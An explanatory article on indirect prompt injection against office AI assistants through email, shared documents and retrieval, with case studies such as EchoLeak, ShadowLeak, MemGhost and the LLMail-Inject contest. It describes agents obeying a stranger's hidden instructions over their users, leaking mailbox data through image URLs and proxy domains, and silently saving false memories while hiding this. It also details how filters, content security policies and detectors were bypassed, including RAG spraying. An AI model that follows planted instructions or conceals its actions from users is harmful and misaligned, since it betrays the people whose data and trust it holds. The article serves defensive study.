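# How indirect prompt injection reaches a model through email, forced document sharing and retrieval-augmented generation

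## How a stranger's text becomes part of a model's input

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts instructions into content such as an email, a shared file or an entry in a company's help pages, and the model follows them when it reads that content while working for someone else. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message from a stranger contains an instruction to look up a confidential file and put part of its contents into a link. If the assistant does this, the stranger has used the employee's access rights without having an account at the company.

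A stranger's text can reach an office assistant in an email, in a document that someone placed in the user's account or search scope without consent (forced sharing), or in a search result from a knowledge base to which outsiders have contributed. Each of these routes is a delivery vector, and the instructions to the model within the planted text are the payload. All three routes depend on one property of language models.

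### One sequence, no firm boundary

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one until it has produced an answer. The sequence it predicts from is called its context. In an assistant, ordinary software builds the context by combining the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation and any content the assistant has fetched. A developer's instruction and a sentence from a stranger's email therefore both reach the model as tokens that influence its predictions.

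Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and a careless program pastes it into its own query. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the program's command and the user's input separately, so the database engine never runs the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. In the post's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve the application, and the tool treats that line as an instruction. David C prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party manipulates into acting for it. On this view,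 good design can reduce the risk but may never remove it.

Chat software inserts special tokens that label each message as coming from the system, the user or a tool (a fetched web page counts as tool output), and developers train models to give these roles different authority. But these labels don't guarantee that the model will tell the roles apart correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) points out that a tiny two-layer network could track the labels exactly, but training doesn't necessarily produce that mechanism. The model may instead learn other cues that work just as well on the training data but fail when an attacker makes them misleading. The study found that every frontier model it tested was highly susceptible to text that imitates another role.

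Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the effect inside the models. They put the same passages of web text under each role's label in turn, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could learn only how the labels changed that activity. They then applied the probe to text that sounds like a user's request but carries the label for tool output. On one model, the text's style outweighed its label, and the probe gave 87.6% probability to "user" and 9.3% to "tool".

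The confusion also correlated with attack success. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that calls tools in a loop) leak data, the attack success rate, meaning the share of trials that reached the attacker's stated goal, rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues also ran a test that bears on cause. In a related attack, they rephrased the planted text to remove its telltale style while keeping its argument, and success fell from 61% to 10%. These results suggest that the present boundary is a learned tendency with an error rate, rather than a rule like a database's, though they don't prove that training could never teach a model to respect the labels.

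### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something into the chat window to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker may have no access to the chat window. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), direct injection requires query access, while indirect injection requires "resource control", the ability to change documents, web pages or other material that the system will take in while running.

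The vocabulary has drifted a little. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says that he coined "prompt injection", after SQL injection, for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. Many people now use it for jailbreaking, in which users coax a model into producing something its maker forbids. Willison's worry is practical: developers who confuse the two assume the problem is the model vendor's embarrassment and ignore it. (The discovery itself has more than one claimant. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, reports that his company, Preamble, found the flaw early and called it command injection.)

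Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. They sorted delivery methods into four kinds. In passive methods, such as poisoning a knowledge base, the attacker plants text and waits for a search to retrieve it. In active methods, the attacker sends the text, for example by emailing someone whose assistant reads their mail. In user-driven methods, the attacker tricks someone into pasting the text in. Hidden methods encode the instructions or fetch them in several steps. Forced document sharing falls somewhere between active and passive, since the attacker shares the document directly with the target but a search may still have to find it.

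The researchers built a mock assistant on OpenAI models of the time, with tools for web search, email, an address book and a simple memory. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4, by placing instructions in invisible comments on a web page that the user had open. The instructions took effect, usually lasted for the whole session, and got past a filter that blocked similar text when a user typed it. Code completion was harder to manipulate, and the injections were much less effective inside larger programs.

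These results are out of date as a measurement of models. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks but did not report success rates, and their mock assistant's tools returned content the researchers had prepared, so the planted text was certain to arrive. The classification has lasted, as has the basic observation that fetched text can take control.

### Connectors and retrieval

An assistant that only chats reads little untrusted text. It can read more through connectors, which are links that let it read or act in another service, such as a mailbox or a file store. Willison describes a dangerous combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A connector that both reads and sends mail has all three. Users can also create this combination by accident, because the Model Context Protocol, a common standard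 for plugging tools into assistants, encourages them to mix tools from different makers.

Connectors make more text available than a model's context can hold, so software has to choose which text to include. It usually does this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the context before the model answers.

Before a language model can answer questions about company documents such as a handbook, a program cuts each document into chunks, short passages of perhaps a few paragraphs, partly because the embedding model that processes them accepts only limited lengths. The embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together, and the program stores the lists in an index. When an employee asks how much notice parental leave requires, the same embedding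 model converts the question. The system compares the result with every stored chunk and keeps the K closest matches, a method called top-K retrieval. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses K = 5 in its experiments. The software then pastes the matching chunks into the context beside the question, and the language model writes its answer.

The basic pipeline selects chunks by closeness in meaning to the user's question and doesn't check who wrote them. An outsider who can get one document into the collection can therefore get a chunk into the context if it ranks high enough. A hostile passage about parental leave, for example, can be as close to a question on that topic as an honest one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model or the prompt that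 the user sees.

### Four stages and their product

For an attack to do harm, four things have to happen. The text is delivered to a place the assistant can read. It is selected into the context. The model follows it. And a channel exists through which the harm is done. Write D, S, F and C for these events, and the chance that one attempt succeeds is

P(success) = P(D) × P(S given D) × P(F given D and S) × P(C given D, S and F).

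Each factor is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded, so the factors can be multiplied even though the stages influence one another. The four stages here describe the conditions necessary for any harm. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) instead divides attacks by what the intruder goes on to do, including persistence and movement to other systems, and counts the 2023 attack on Bing Chat as a three-stage case.

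Delivery and selection are separate steps that are easily confused. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) notes that an attacker who plants content cannot control whether or when an agent reads it, and McHugh calls cover text that no search retrieves "a dud". Chang and colleagues tested this on 11 standard search collections, covering subjects such as news, finance and scientific abstracts. Natural questions never retrieved malicious text that had not been adapted to the search. They fairly criticize most earlier evaluations for skipping this obstacle, for instance by putting the attack in the latest email and having the user ask for the latest email. They also show that a deliberate attacker can raise the chance of selection to nearly 100%, so the obstacle is much weaker against skilled attackers than against careless ones.

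Developers' own tests often cover only what happens after text has been selected for the model's input. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan took 85 recorded agent runs, inserted attack text at points that outsiders could plausibly reach, and replayed each run from there. An attack succeeded if it achieved its assigned objective within one turn. The success rate from such a test measures how the model behaves once it has received the attack text, so it should not be treated as a measure of the whole product.

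The third factor also depends heavily on the attacker's wording. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary fake user command in a web page, the attack succeeded 0 to 2% of the time against models from 2025, except for one small open model, where it reached 26%. After they added text imitating the model's own reasoning, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%.

In the last stage, an attacker who wants data needs an exfiltration channel, such as an image that loads automatically or a tool that sends mail. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT acts at this stage. According to the description that Willison quotes, it limits outgoing network requests but does not keep injections out of the content that ChatGPT processes, so they can still distort an answer. Some attacks need no channel beyond the answer itself. For example, an attack that aims to produce a false summary is complete when the user reads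 and trusts it.

Here is an invented example. An attacker's message has a 0.9 chance of delivery, a 0.3 chance of selection, a 0.1 chance that the model follows it and a 0.5 chance of a working channel:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0135, or 1.35%.

Each message has a 1.35% chance of success, but sending many emails costs little. Over 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0135)¹⁰⁰, about 74%. Cutting the last factor from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers that chance to about 13%, as would a tenfold cut at any other stage.

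Real attempts are not independent, because a hundred copies of one message meet the same spam filter, search system and model. Suppose the 0.1 in the example reflects uncertainty about the wording, with a one in ten chance that the model always follows it and a nine in ten chance that it never does. Then the probability of at least one success is only about 10%, whether the attacker sends 100 copies or a thousand. Dependence can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure and rewrite the message. David C expects attackers to need this kind of refining and advises defenders to watch for failed tool calls, which may expose it early.

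### What the victim has to do

Press reports and security advisories often call these attacks zero-click, meaning that the victim does not have to click a link, open a file or do anything else unusual. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, applies the term to an email that Copilot only has to process, with no further action by the user. Its threat model still assumes that the victim asks Copilot something from time to time. An ordinary question can bring the planted text into the context, and the data can then leak without anyone noticing. The attack would not be zero-click if the data could leave only through a link that the user had to click.

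### What the three routes share, and where they differ

On all three routes the attacker relies on the assistant's privileges, and so needs either no account on the victim's system or only one with few privileges. Reddy and Gujral describe an attacker who cannot query Copilot and can only send content to the organisation. A forced share may require an ordinary account on the same file service. For knowledge bases, *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) assumes an outsider who writes through legitimate channels such as product reviews and support tickets.

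| Route | Who may write | What selects the text | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | The user's request, the order of arrival or a mailbox search | Until someone deletes the message |
| Forced sharing | Anyone the file service allows to share with the user | A search across files, or the user opening the document | Until someone removes the document or the access |
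| Knowledge base | Anyone with a channel that feeds the collection | Usually top-K retrieval | Until someone removes the passage from the index |

An email can usually be selected from only one mailbox, and the attacker gets more tries by sending more mail. Ahmed and colleagues point out that one poisoned document in a shared knowledge base can affect every user whose question retrieves it. The attacker writes the document once and gets another try each time anyone asks a relevant question.

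## Emails the assistant reads directly: summaries, inbox triage and background agents

Email is the easiest of the three routes for a stranger to use, because it requires only the address. The mailbox's owner also expects much of the incoming text to contain requests. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses email for an attack on personal agents partly because mail contains facts, commitments and requests that an agent is supposed to read, remember and act on.

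According to a 2026 Menlo report quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email, more than have given them access to web browsers, cloud storage or calendars.

### What mail filters check

Mail providers usually check who sent a message before it reaches the inbox. SPF checks whether the sending server has permission to send for a domain. DKIM verifies a cryptographic signature on the message, and DMARC ties both results to the address in the "From" line and specifies how the receiving provider should handle failures. Someone who registers a new domain and configures it correctly can send any text and still pass all three checks. Zhang and colleagues add that hostile text can also arrive through a compromised account, a forwarded message, a mailing list, or a notification from a calendar or document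 service.

The model may never receive the results of an email's authentication checks. According to Zhang and colleagues, mailbox interfaces such as Gmail's give an agent the sender, subject, date, body and attachments, but not the raw authentication headers.

Spam filters examine content mostly for signs of known threats, such as a link to a malicious site or an infected file. An email with instructions for an AI assistant may contain neither. A filter could look for instructions instead, but ordinary work email is full of them. A request to forward an invoice by noon may come from a colleague or from an attacker who hopes an assistant will follow it.

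### What the assistant receives

A person sees an email as one message, but the assistant's software receives it as a set of parts, and an attacker can write in any of them.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which some teams put their injected instructions in the subject line and made the body look like normal mail.

An email's body often comes in two versions, one in plain text and one in HTML. A mail program normally displays the HTML version, while an assistant or a filter may read the other, and the mail format doesn't require the two to match. promptbait's *prompt phishing email* (2025) documents a phishing message to Gmail users that exploited this gap. The recipient saw a notice about an expiring password, while the plain-text version held a prompt meant to draw AI tools into long reasoning so that they wouldn't label the message as phishing.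 An attacker can also hide text in the HTML version, for instance by styling it to be invisible.

The sender supplies any quoted thread below the new text of an email and can invent the whole exchange, even though it looks like a record of earlier messages. Some contest teams appended made-up conversations that discussed the email or reported progress on a task.

The text of an attachment reaches the model only if the assistant's software opens the file. Zhang and colleagues tested only text in the email body and left attachments, embedded images and calendar invitations to later work.

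Products differ in which parts of an email they pass to the model, and a scanner that reads the HTML version gives little protection to an assistant that reads the plain-text version.

### The user asks for a summary

The simplest trigger is a user asking for a summary of an email. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw in Gemini for Workspace, Google's office assistant, that a researcher reported to Mozilla's 0DIN bug bounty programme. The attacker sends an email with harmless visible text and a hidden instruction. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini reads both and adds a security alert to the summary, worded as if it came from Google. In an example from *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (TechBriefly, 2025), the alert warned of a compromised Gmail password and gave a phone number for support.

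The attack requires very little across the four stages. Selection is certain because the user picks the message, and the false summary needs no outgoing connection. But the attack isn't zero-click, because the victim still has to believe the alert and call the number. The attacker gains a more trusted place for the lie, since a reader who would distrust a strange email may believe a warning in Google's own summary panel.

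TechRepublic's *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries* notes that the email has no attachment, so users and spam filters may not treat it as suspicious. According to TechBriefly, Google responded that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of the attack in real use.

Figueroa's post shows that the attack could work in July 2025, but does not measure how often it did. In a later laboratory test, reported by ReversingLabs, the security firm Forcepoint also altered an email summary without any sign to the reader. The summariser it used had no safeguards around the model, so the test is evidence that the mechanism works but provides little evidence about commercial products.

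### An agent works through many messages

A prompt injection in an email can make an assistant's summary of it misleading. If the assistant is an agent that reads the whole mailbox, it can also reach the user's other messages, which are often what the attacker wants.

Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode launched in February 2025, reads many sources and writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a single crafted email made the agent leak sensitive data from the inbox. The instructions were in the email's HTML, where the user would not notice them. The agent had access to the mailbox and the web, so it could collect private data and send it out.

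Radware calls the attack zero-click because the user did not have to open the email, only start the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* reports that the attack required a connected Gmail account and a request for sources from the web.

Earlier attacks leaked data through the user's device, typically when an app loaded an image from an address that contained the stolen text. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent the data out, so a company monitoring its own network and laptops would not have seen it leave. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

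Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports an attack of the older, image-based kind. A user asked the AI assistant in Superhuman, an email app, to summarise recent mail. One hostile message made the assistant submit content from dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a form that the attacker controlled. The app had a list of permitted image sources, but the list included a domain that also stored any data sent to it in a web address. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

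### How often such emails work: the LLMail-Inject contest

These product cases do not include success rates. LLMail-Inject, a public contest organised mainly by Microsoft researchers, recorded every attempt, including failures. Entrants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send specified content to a specified recipient without its user's request.

The contest had four levels. On level 1 the user asked for a summary of the two latest emails, and on level 2 for a summary of the ten latest. In both cases the emails included the attacker's. On levels 3 and 4 the user asked about a topic, and the assistant searched the mailbox and read the ten best matches. Level 4 also required the outgoing message to contain a profit forecast from another email, so it tested data theft.

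Entrants faced five defensive set-ups:

- Spotlighting marks the emails with delimiters and altered spacing, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside the marked text.
- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier, examines the text for signs of injection.
- An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt asking it to flag injections.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, to detect a drift away from the user's task.
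- The last set-up combined all four.

The rules favoured the attackers, who knew how each defence worked and how the assistant would select emails. They could not see the assistant's reply, but after each submission they learned which objectives they had met, and failed attempts carried no penalty. Across two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 different prompts.

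Most attempts failed. Of about 371,000 submissions in the first phase, 362,000 reached the model's context. Around 180,000 of those escaped detection, and 7,200 of the undetected ones made the assistant call its mail tool. Of these, 3,000 had both the right recipient and the right content, about 0.8% of all first-phase submissions.

The assistant was more likely to call the mail tool for emails that a defence detected. It did so for 34,000 of the 183,000 flagged emails, or about 19%, against 4% of those that escaped detection. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off in which wording that evades a detector tends to lose some of its effect on the model.

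Persistent attackers did much better than the 0.8% suggests. On level 4, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, 60% of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier eventually did, compared with 32% for the LLM judge and 17% for all the defences together. Successful teams made an average of 89 failed submissions against the classifier and 506 against the judge, though this varied widely between teams. Few real attackers could send one person 500 trial emails and receive a report on each, but attackers can practise on a copy of the assistant before sending anything.

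Reading more mail at once may also add to the risk. GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack on level 1, where it read only two emails, and attacks succeeded more often with longer contexts. But this is one small model from 2024, and attacks on Phi-3, the other model in the contest, succeeded least often on level 4.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. No submission then beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed many things at once, so a defender can't tell from this result which change to copy. The second phase also used only the two levels without a mailbox search.

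Both contest models are now history, but the emails can still test newer ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed collected attacks without adapting them. The emails triggered the unauthorised tool call 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and about 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, followed 32%, although its rate on earlier benchmarks had been below 5%. (These replays measure the model's behaviour alone, so they should not be compared with the 0.8%, which also counts the work of the detectors.)

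Because old attacks may understate what new ones can do, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails from a list of techniques that had worked in the contest. Of these, 90 (18%) succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2. Nobody refined the emails after seeing the results, so these rates are not upper limits for either model.

### An agent runs on a schedule, unseen

Some personal agents check the inbox without waiting for a request. A scheduler can start OpenClaw, an open-source agent, at regular intervals, for instance to look for urgent mail. Zhang and colleagues call this background execution. The agent notifies the user only if some condition is met, so a run may end without any visible message. In foreground execution, the user makes a request and sees the reply. OpenClaw also keeps notes about its user in text files and loads the most important ones at the start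 of every session.

The MemGhost attack uses one email to plant a false memory in an agent that keeps notes between sessions. One example from the tests, reported by The Hacker News, is a false note that the daily limit on the user's Zelle payments had risen to $10,000. The attack fully succeeds when the agent saves the note, the user sees no sign of it, and the note changes the agent's behaviour in a later session. Once the note is saved, deleting the email doesn't help, because the agent has its own copy.

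The attacker sends a single email and gets no feedback, so Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to write the emails by practising on a local imitation of a personal agent. They rewarded the model when the imitation saved the false note without revealing this in its visible reply. The imitation did not need to match the victim's model or private settings exactly.

The researchers tested the attack on WhisperBench, a set of 108 cases with consequences ranging from financial loss to health risks. In each case, a real mail server delivers one hostile email among harmless ones, and the user asks a related question in a later session. The researchers used 52 cases for training and held out 56 for testing. The two main targets were OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 and an agent they built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

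| Agent and type of run | Note saved | Hidden from user | Later behaviour changed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw, user asks what it did | 67.9% | 7.1% | 48.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK, background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK, foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
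| Claude Code SDK, user asks what it did | 33.9% | 23.2% | 33.9% | 23.2% |

Most of the attacks' success came from the generated wording. Five handwritten attacks, including a plain request to save the note silently, never fully succeeded against either agent. Testing with only such crude emails would have made both agents look safe.

Full success on OpenClaw also fell from 75.0% to 1.8% when the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The request exposed attacks far more reliably than it prevented them. The agent still saved the false note in about two thirds of cases, but a user who read the report could then remove it. Users don't get that chance when a scheduled run ends without a message. One cheaper model, MiniMax-M2.5, exposed many attacks by accident because it printed its intermediate reasoning in its replies. Zhang and colleagues expect such accidental protection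 to fade as agents get better at working quietly.

The attack also got past defences designed to stop prompt injection. DataSentinel, a detector that inspected each incoming email, missed about 92% of the malicious ones. Meta SecAlign still saved the false note in about 49% of cases.

The headline figure of 87.5% needs two qualifications. The first is that the test cases were preselected. The researchers began with 200 candidate false notes, inserted each directly into the memory of OpenClaw on GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour as intended. The test therefore covers only notes that this agent was already known to act on once they were in its memory, and an attacker using a different note might succeed less often.

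The second is that every trial starts after the email has arrived, so the paper doesn't test whether the messages would get past a spam filter. On 16 July 2026 the first author, Yechao Zhang, told The Hacker News that the team had since sent the emails from an ordinary Gmail account to a Gmail inbox connected to OpenClaw. Some variants went to spam or were filtered out, but in more than half the cases the agent still saved the payload to its memory without explicitly notifying the user. This result is not in the paper, and it covers only whether the agent saved the note, not whether the note affected later answers.

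OpenClaw's developers objected to the set-up. They told The Hacker News that they advise using a separate reader agent, without memory, file or shell tools, to process untrusted mail and pass only a summary to the main agent. The paper did not test that arrangement. It would remove the direct path from the email to the memory files, although the summary would still contain text derived from the attacker's. The developers also cited a public challenge in which thousands of emails failed to extract a secret from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model that the researchers had left out because of cost. That challenge tested data theft, so its result doesn't show whether the agent would resist false memories.

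### A warning that came after the action

Warning the user about a malicious instruction protects them less if the agent has already acted on it. In 2026, the security research team Salt Labs tested Manus, a general-purpose agent, with Gmail connected. TechRadar reports that Manus flagged the first hidden instruction as malicious and told the user, but the researchers concluded that the agent had been trying to follow the instruction until a security mechanism interrupted it.

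They then sent harmless code in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the code on its server while decoding it, and the warning appeared only afterwards. The safeguard failed because it depended on recognising danger in time. The code ran only a basic test, so the experiment showed that text in an email could become a running program, but not what an attacker could have stolen. Salt Labs reported the flaw, which has since been fixed.

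### Attempts by real attackers

Criminals have begun to write emails for machines as well as people, though some of these target the mail filter rather than the assistant. A password-expiry email from August 2025 contained a prompt in its plain-text part. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) treats it as a possible attempt to manipulate automated security analysis.

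In May 2026 the email security company Sublime described phishing emails padded with invisible, harmless text. One contained an Adidas newsletter and another an entire romance novel, according to IT Brew. The padding is meant to dilute the signs of phishing so that an AI-based filter classifies the message as safe, as Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* explains. This is closer to the old tactic of adding innocent words to get spam past a filter than to indirect prompt injection, as Hackread calls it, because the padding contains no instructions for the model to follow.

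Luke Wescott, a Sublime engineer, told IT Brew that he had observed "a few dozen" unique cases in the week of the interview, but said, "We did not see it work." The count can't be turned into a rate without the number of emails Sublime examined.

A campaign that the security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026 targets the recipient and the recipient's assistant with the same message. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the sample resembled internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters based on reputation. The message contained a password-protected attachment, the password, and a hidden instruction that could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Someone who had ignored the message might then open it on the assistant's advice.

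Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Like the Gemini attack, this one works without an exfiltration channel if an employee trusts the summary.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine's account gives no count of assistants that followed the instructions or people who then opened the attachment. The sample is good evidence that someone is trying this and that a reputation filter rated at least one such email as trustworthy. It does not show that the hidden half of the email had any effect, since the ordinary phishing lure could have worked without it.

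## Emails found by searching the mailbox: the EchoLeak case

An attacker's email can take effect long after it arrives. It stays in the mailbox until the user asks the assistant about something else and the assistant's search returns the email as relevant. The user doesn't have to open it or ask about recent mail.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) points out that in an email assistant with RAG, any message in the mailbox, including an adversary's, can enter the context unless the developer restricts the search. Delivering the email is as easy as before, but the attacker now has to write one that the search will return for a question the user hasn't asked yet. Two levels of the LLMail-Inject contest simulated this setup, and EchoLeak showed that such an attack was possible in a commercial product.

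### From an ordinary question to a leaked secret

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, discovered the flaw and describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Copilot answered employees' questions by searching their organisation's mail, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the answers. Only employees could question Copilot, but anyone could add text to the mail it searched by sending an employee an email.

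The attack had five steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee a long email that looks like a guide to office procedures and contains instructions.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, for instance about leave of absence.
3. Copilot's search returns part of the attacker's email along with internal material.
4. The model follows the instructions. It picks a sensitive detail from its context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
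5. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the detail to the attacker's server.

The attack could leak anything in the context at that moment, including the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker couldn't know what a future question would bring up, so the instructions had the model select which secret to leak.

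### Why four safeguards failed

Microsoft ran classifiers that were supposed to catch indirect prompt injection, which it calls a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA), before it reached the model. Aim's email got past them because its instructions appeared to be for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would probably help, but only up to a point, since an honest colleague may also ask someone to find a confidential figure and pass it on.

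The attacker then had to get the data out. A link with the secret in its address would send it to the attacker's server if the user clicked, so Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. Those answers were in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat page converts into formatted text. Copilot's filter recognised the usual Markdown syntax for links but missed an alternative that the page also displayed as a link. The same gap existed for images, which browsers load without a click.

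The next obstacle was Microsoft's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser could load images on the Copilot page. The attacker's domain was not on it. But the list was long, so the researchers looked for a permitted service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, which worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and then one in Teams, which needed no invitation. The Teams service normally fetches images for link previews, according to a Microsoft employee's comment cited in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

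The browser therefore contacted Teams, which the policy allowed. Teams then contacted the attacker's server, and the policy did not control that second request. The Superhuman attack similarly exploited a permitted domain that could pass data to an attacker.

Copilot's source references could still have led the user to the strange email. To prevent this, the attacker wrote in the email that its "recipient" must never refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the references. The references were a safeguard only if Copilot included them, and it was already following the attacker's instructions. Reddy and Gujral add that the leak would have looked to the user like a broken image or link.

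The link filter and the list of image sources had specific gaps that Microsoft could close. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing embedded images and the kind of link the filter had missed from content arriving from outside. That blocks this exfiltration channel, but it doesn't stop the model from following a stranger's instructions.

### RAG spraying: one email, many topics

Copilot's search still had to return the email. An email on one subject has one embedding, or a few close together, so the search returns it only for questions close to that subject. An attacker could research what a particular employee is likely to ask, but Ravia says this gives a relatively poor retrieval rate.

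His team's solution was "RAG spraying", spreading the hostile text over as many topics as possible. An attacker can do this with many emails or with one long email that the software cuts into chunks. Aim used one long email. Each section had a heading on a common office subject, such as staff induction or leave of absence, and repeated the attack instructions underneath, so whichever section matched the question would include them.

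Suppose, with invented figures, that each section of an email matches 2% of an employee's questions and that no two sections match the same question. For each question, the search then has a 2% chance of returning an email with one section and a 16% chance of returning an email with eight. Over ten independent questions, the chance that the search returns the email at least once is about 18% with one section and 83% with eight. The attacker sends only one email in either case, and each question the employee asks is another chance for the search to return it.

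The researchers had also considered a subtler method, making small changes to the characters in a text. Such changes can move the text's embedding a long way while leaving the text readable to a language model. They tested this on one of OpenAI's embedding models using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning an exact match in direction. The similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, which was lower than the same model's score for two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science.

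To use this method well, the team would have needed to know which embedding model Copilot used, and they weren't sure that its search relied on embeddings at all. The plain headings required no such knowledge, and Ravia reports that they were enough for Copilot to return the email for questions on various topics. His demonstration is good evidence that spraying can work on a real product, but he gives no retrieval rate, so there is little evidence of how often it would have worked.

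### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia coined the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened once the email was in the context. In a scope violation, instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The EchoLeak email came from outside the organisation and contained instructions about other material, including internal documents and earlier messages in the chat. This is the confused deputy problem again, applied to data within a single context.

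His argument for a separate term comes from the history of software security. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. Naming one variety, the stack overflow, helped programmers develop a specific protection against it, and he hopes that a narrower name will do the same for this kind of prompt injection. (Aim had a commercial interest here, since it had developed guardrails against scope violations.)

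In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a post about the write-up of the same name, Willison (2025) doubts that this is a new pattern or needs its own term. He considers EchoLeak an extended version of data-theft attacks already seen in a dozen products. He thinks the underlying fault is still the missing boundary between trusted and untrusted text.

Willison seems right about the novelty. The term may still help people designing defences, because it directs attention to whose data an instruction touches, which a system could check without recognising hostile wording. The system would need a provenance label on each text, recording who wrote it and how far to trust it. The term also leaves out some injections. The one that put a false security warning in Gemini's email summaries was not a scope violation, because it didn't use any private data.

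### Zero-click, but not without a user

The victim had to ask Copilot a question for the attack to work, although Ravia said it worked "without relying on specific user behavior". SC Media describes Aim's demonstration video, in which the victim sends Copilot a message about a subject mentioned in the attacker's email, and Copilot then produces the image. The attack would have leaked nothing from an employee who never used Copilot, or never asked about anything close to the email's topics.

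Only the image attack through Teams was zero-click. Aim's first version required the user to click a link, and the SharePoint version required them to accept an invitation.

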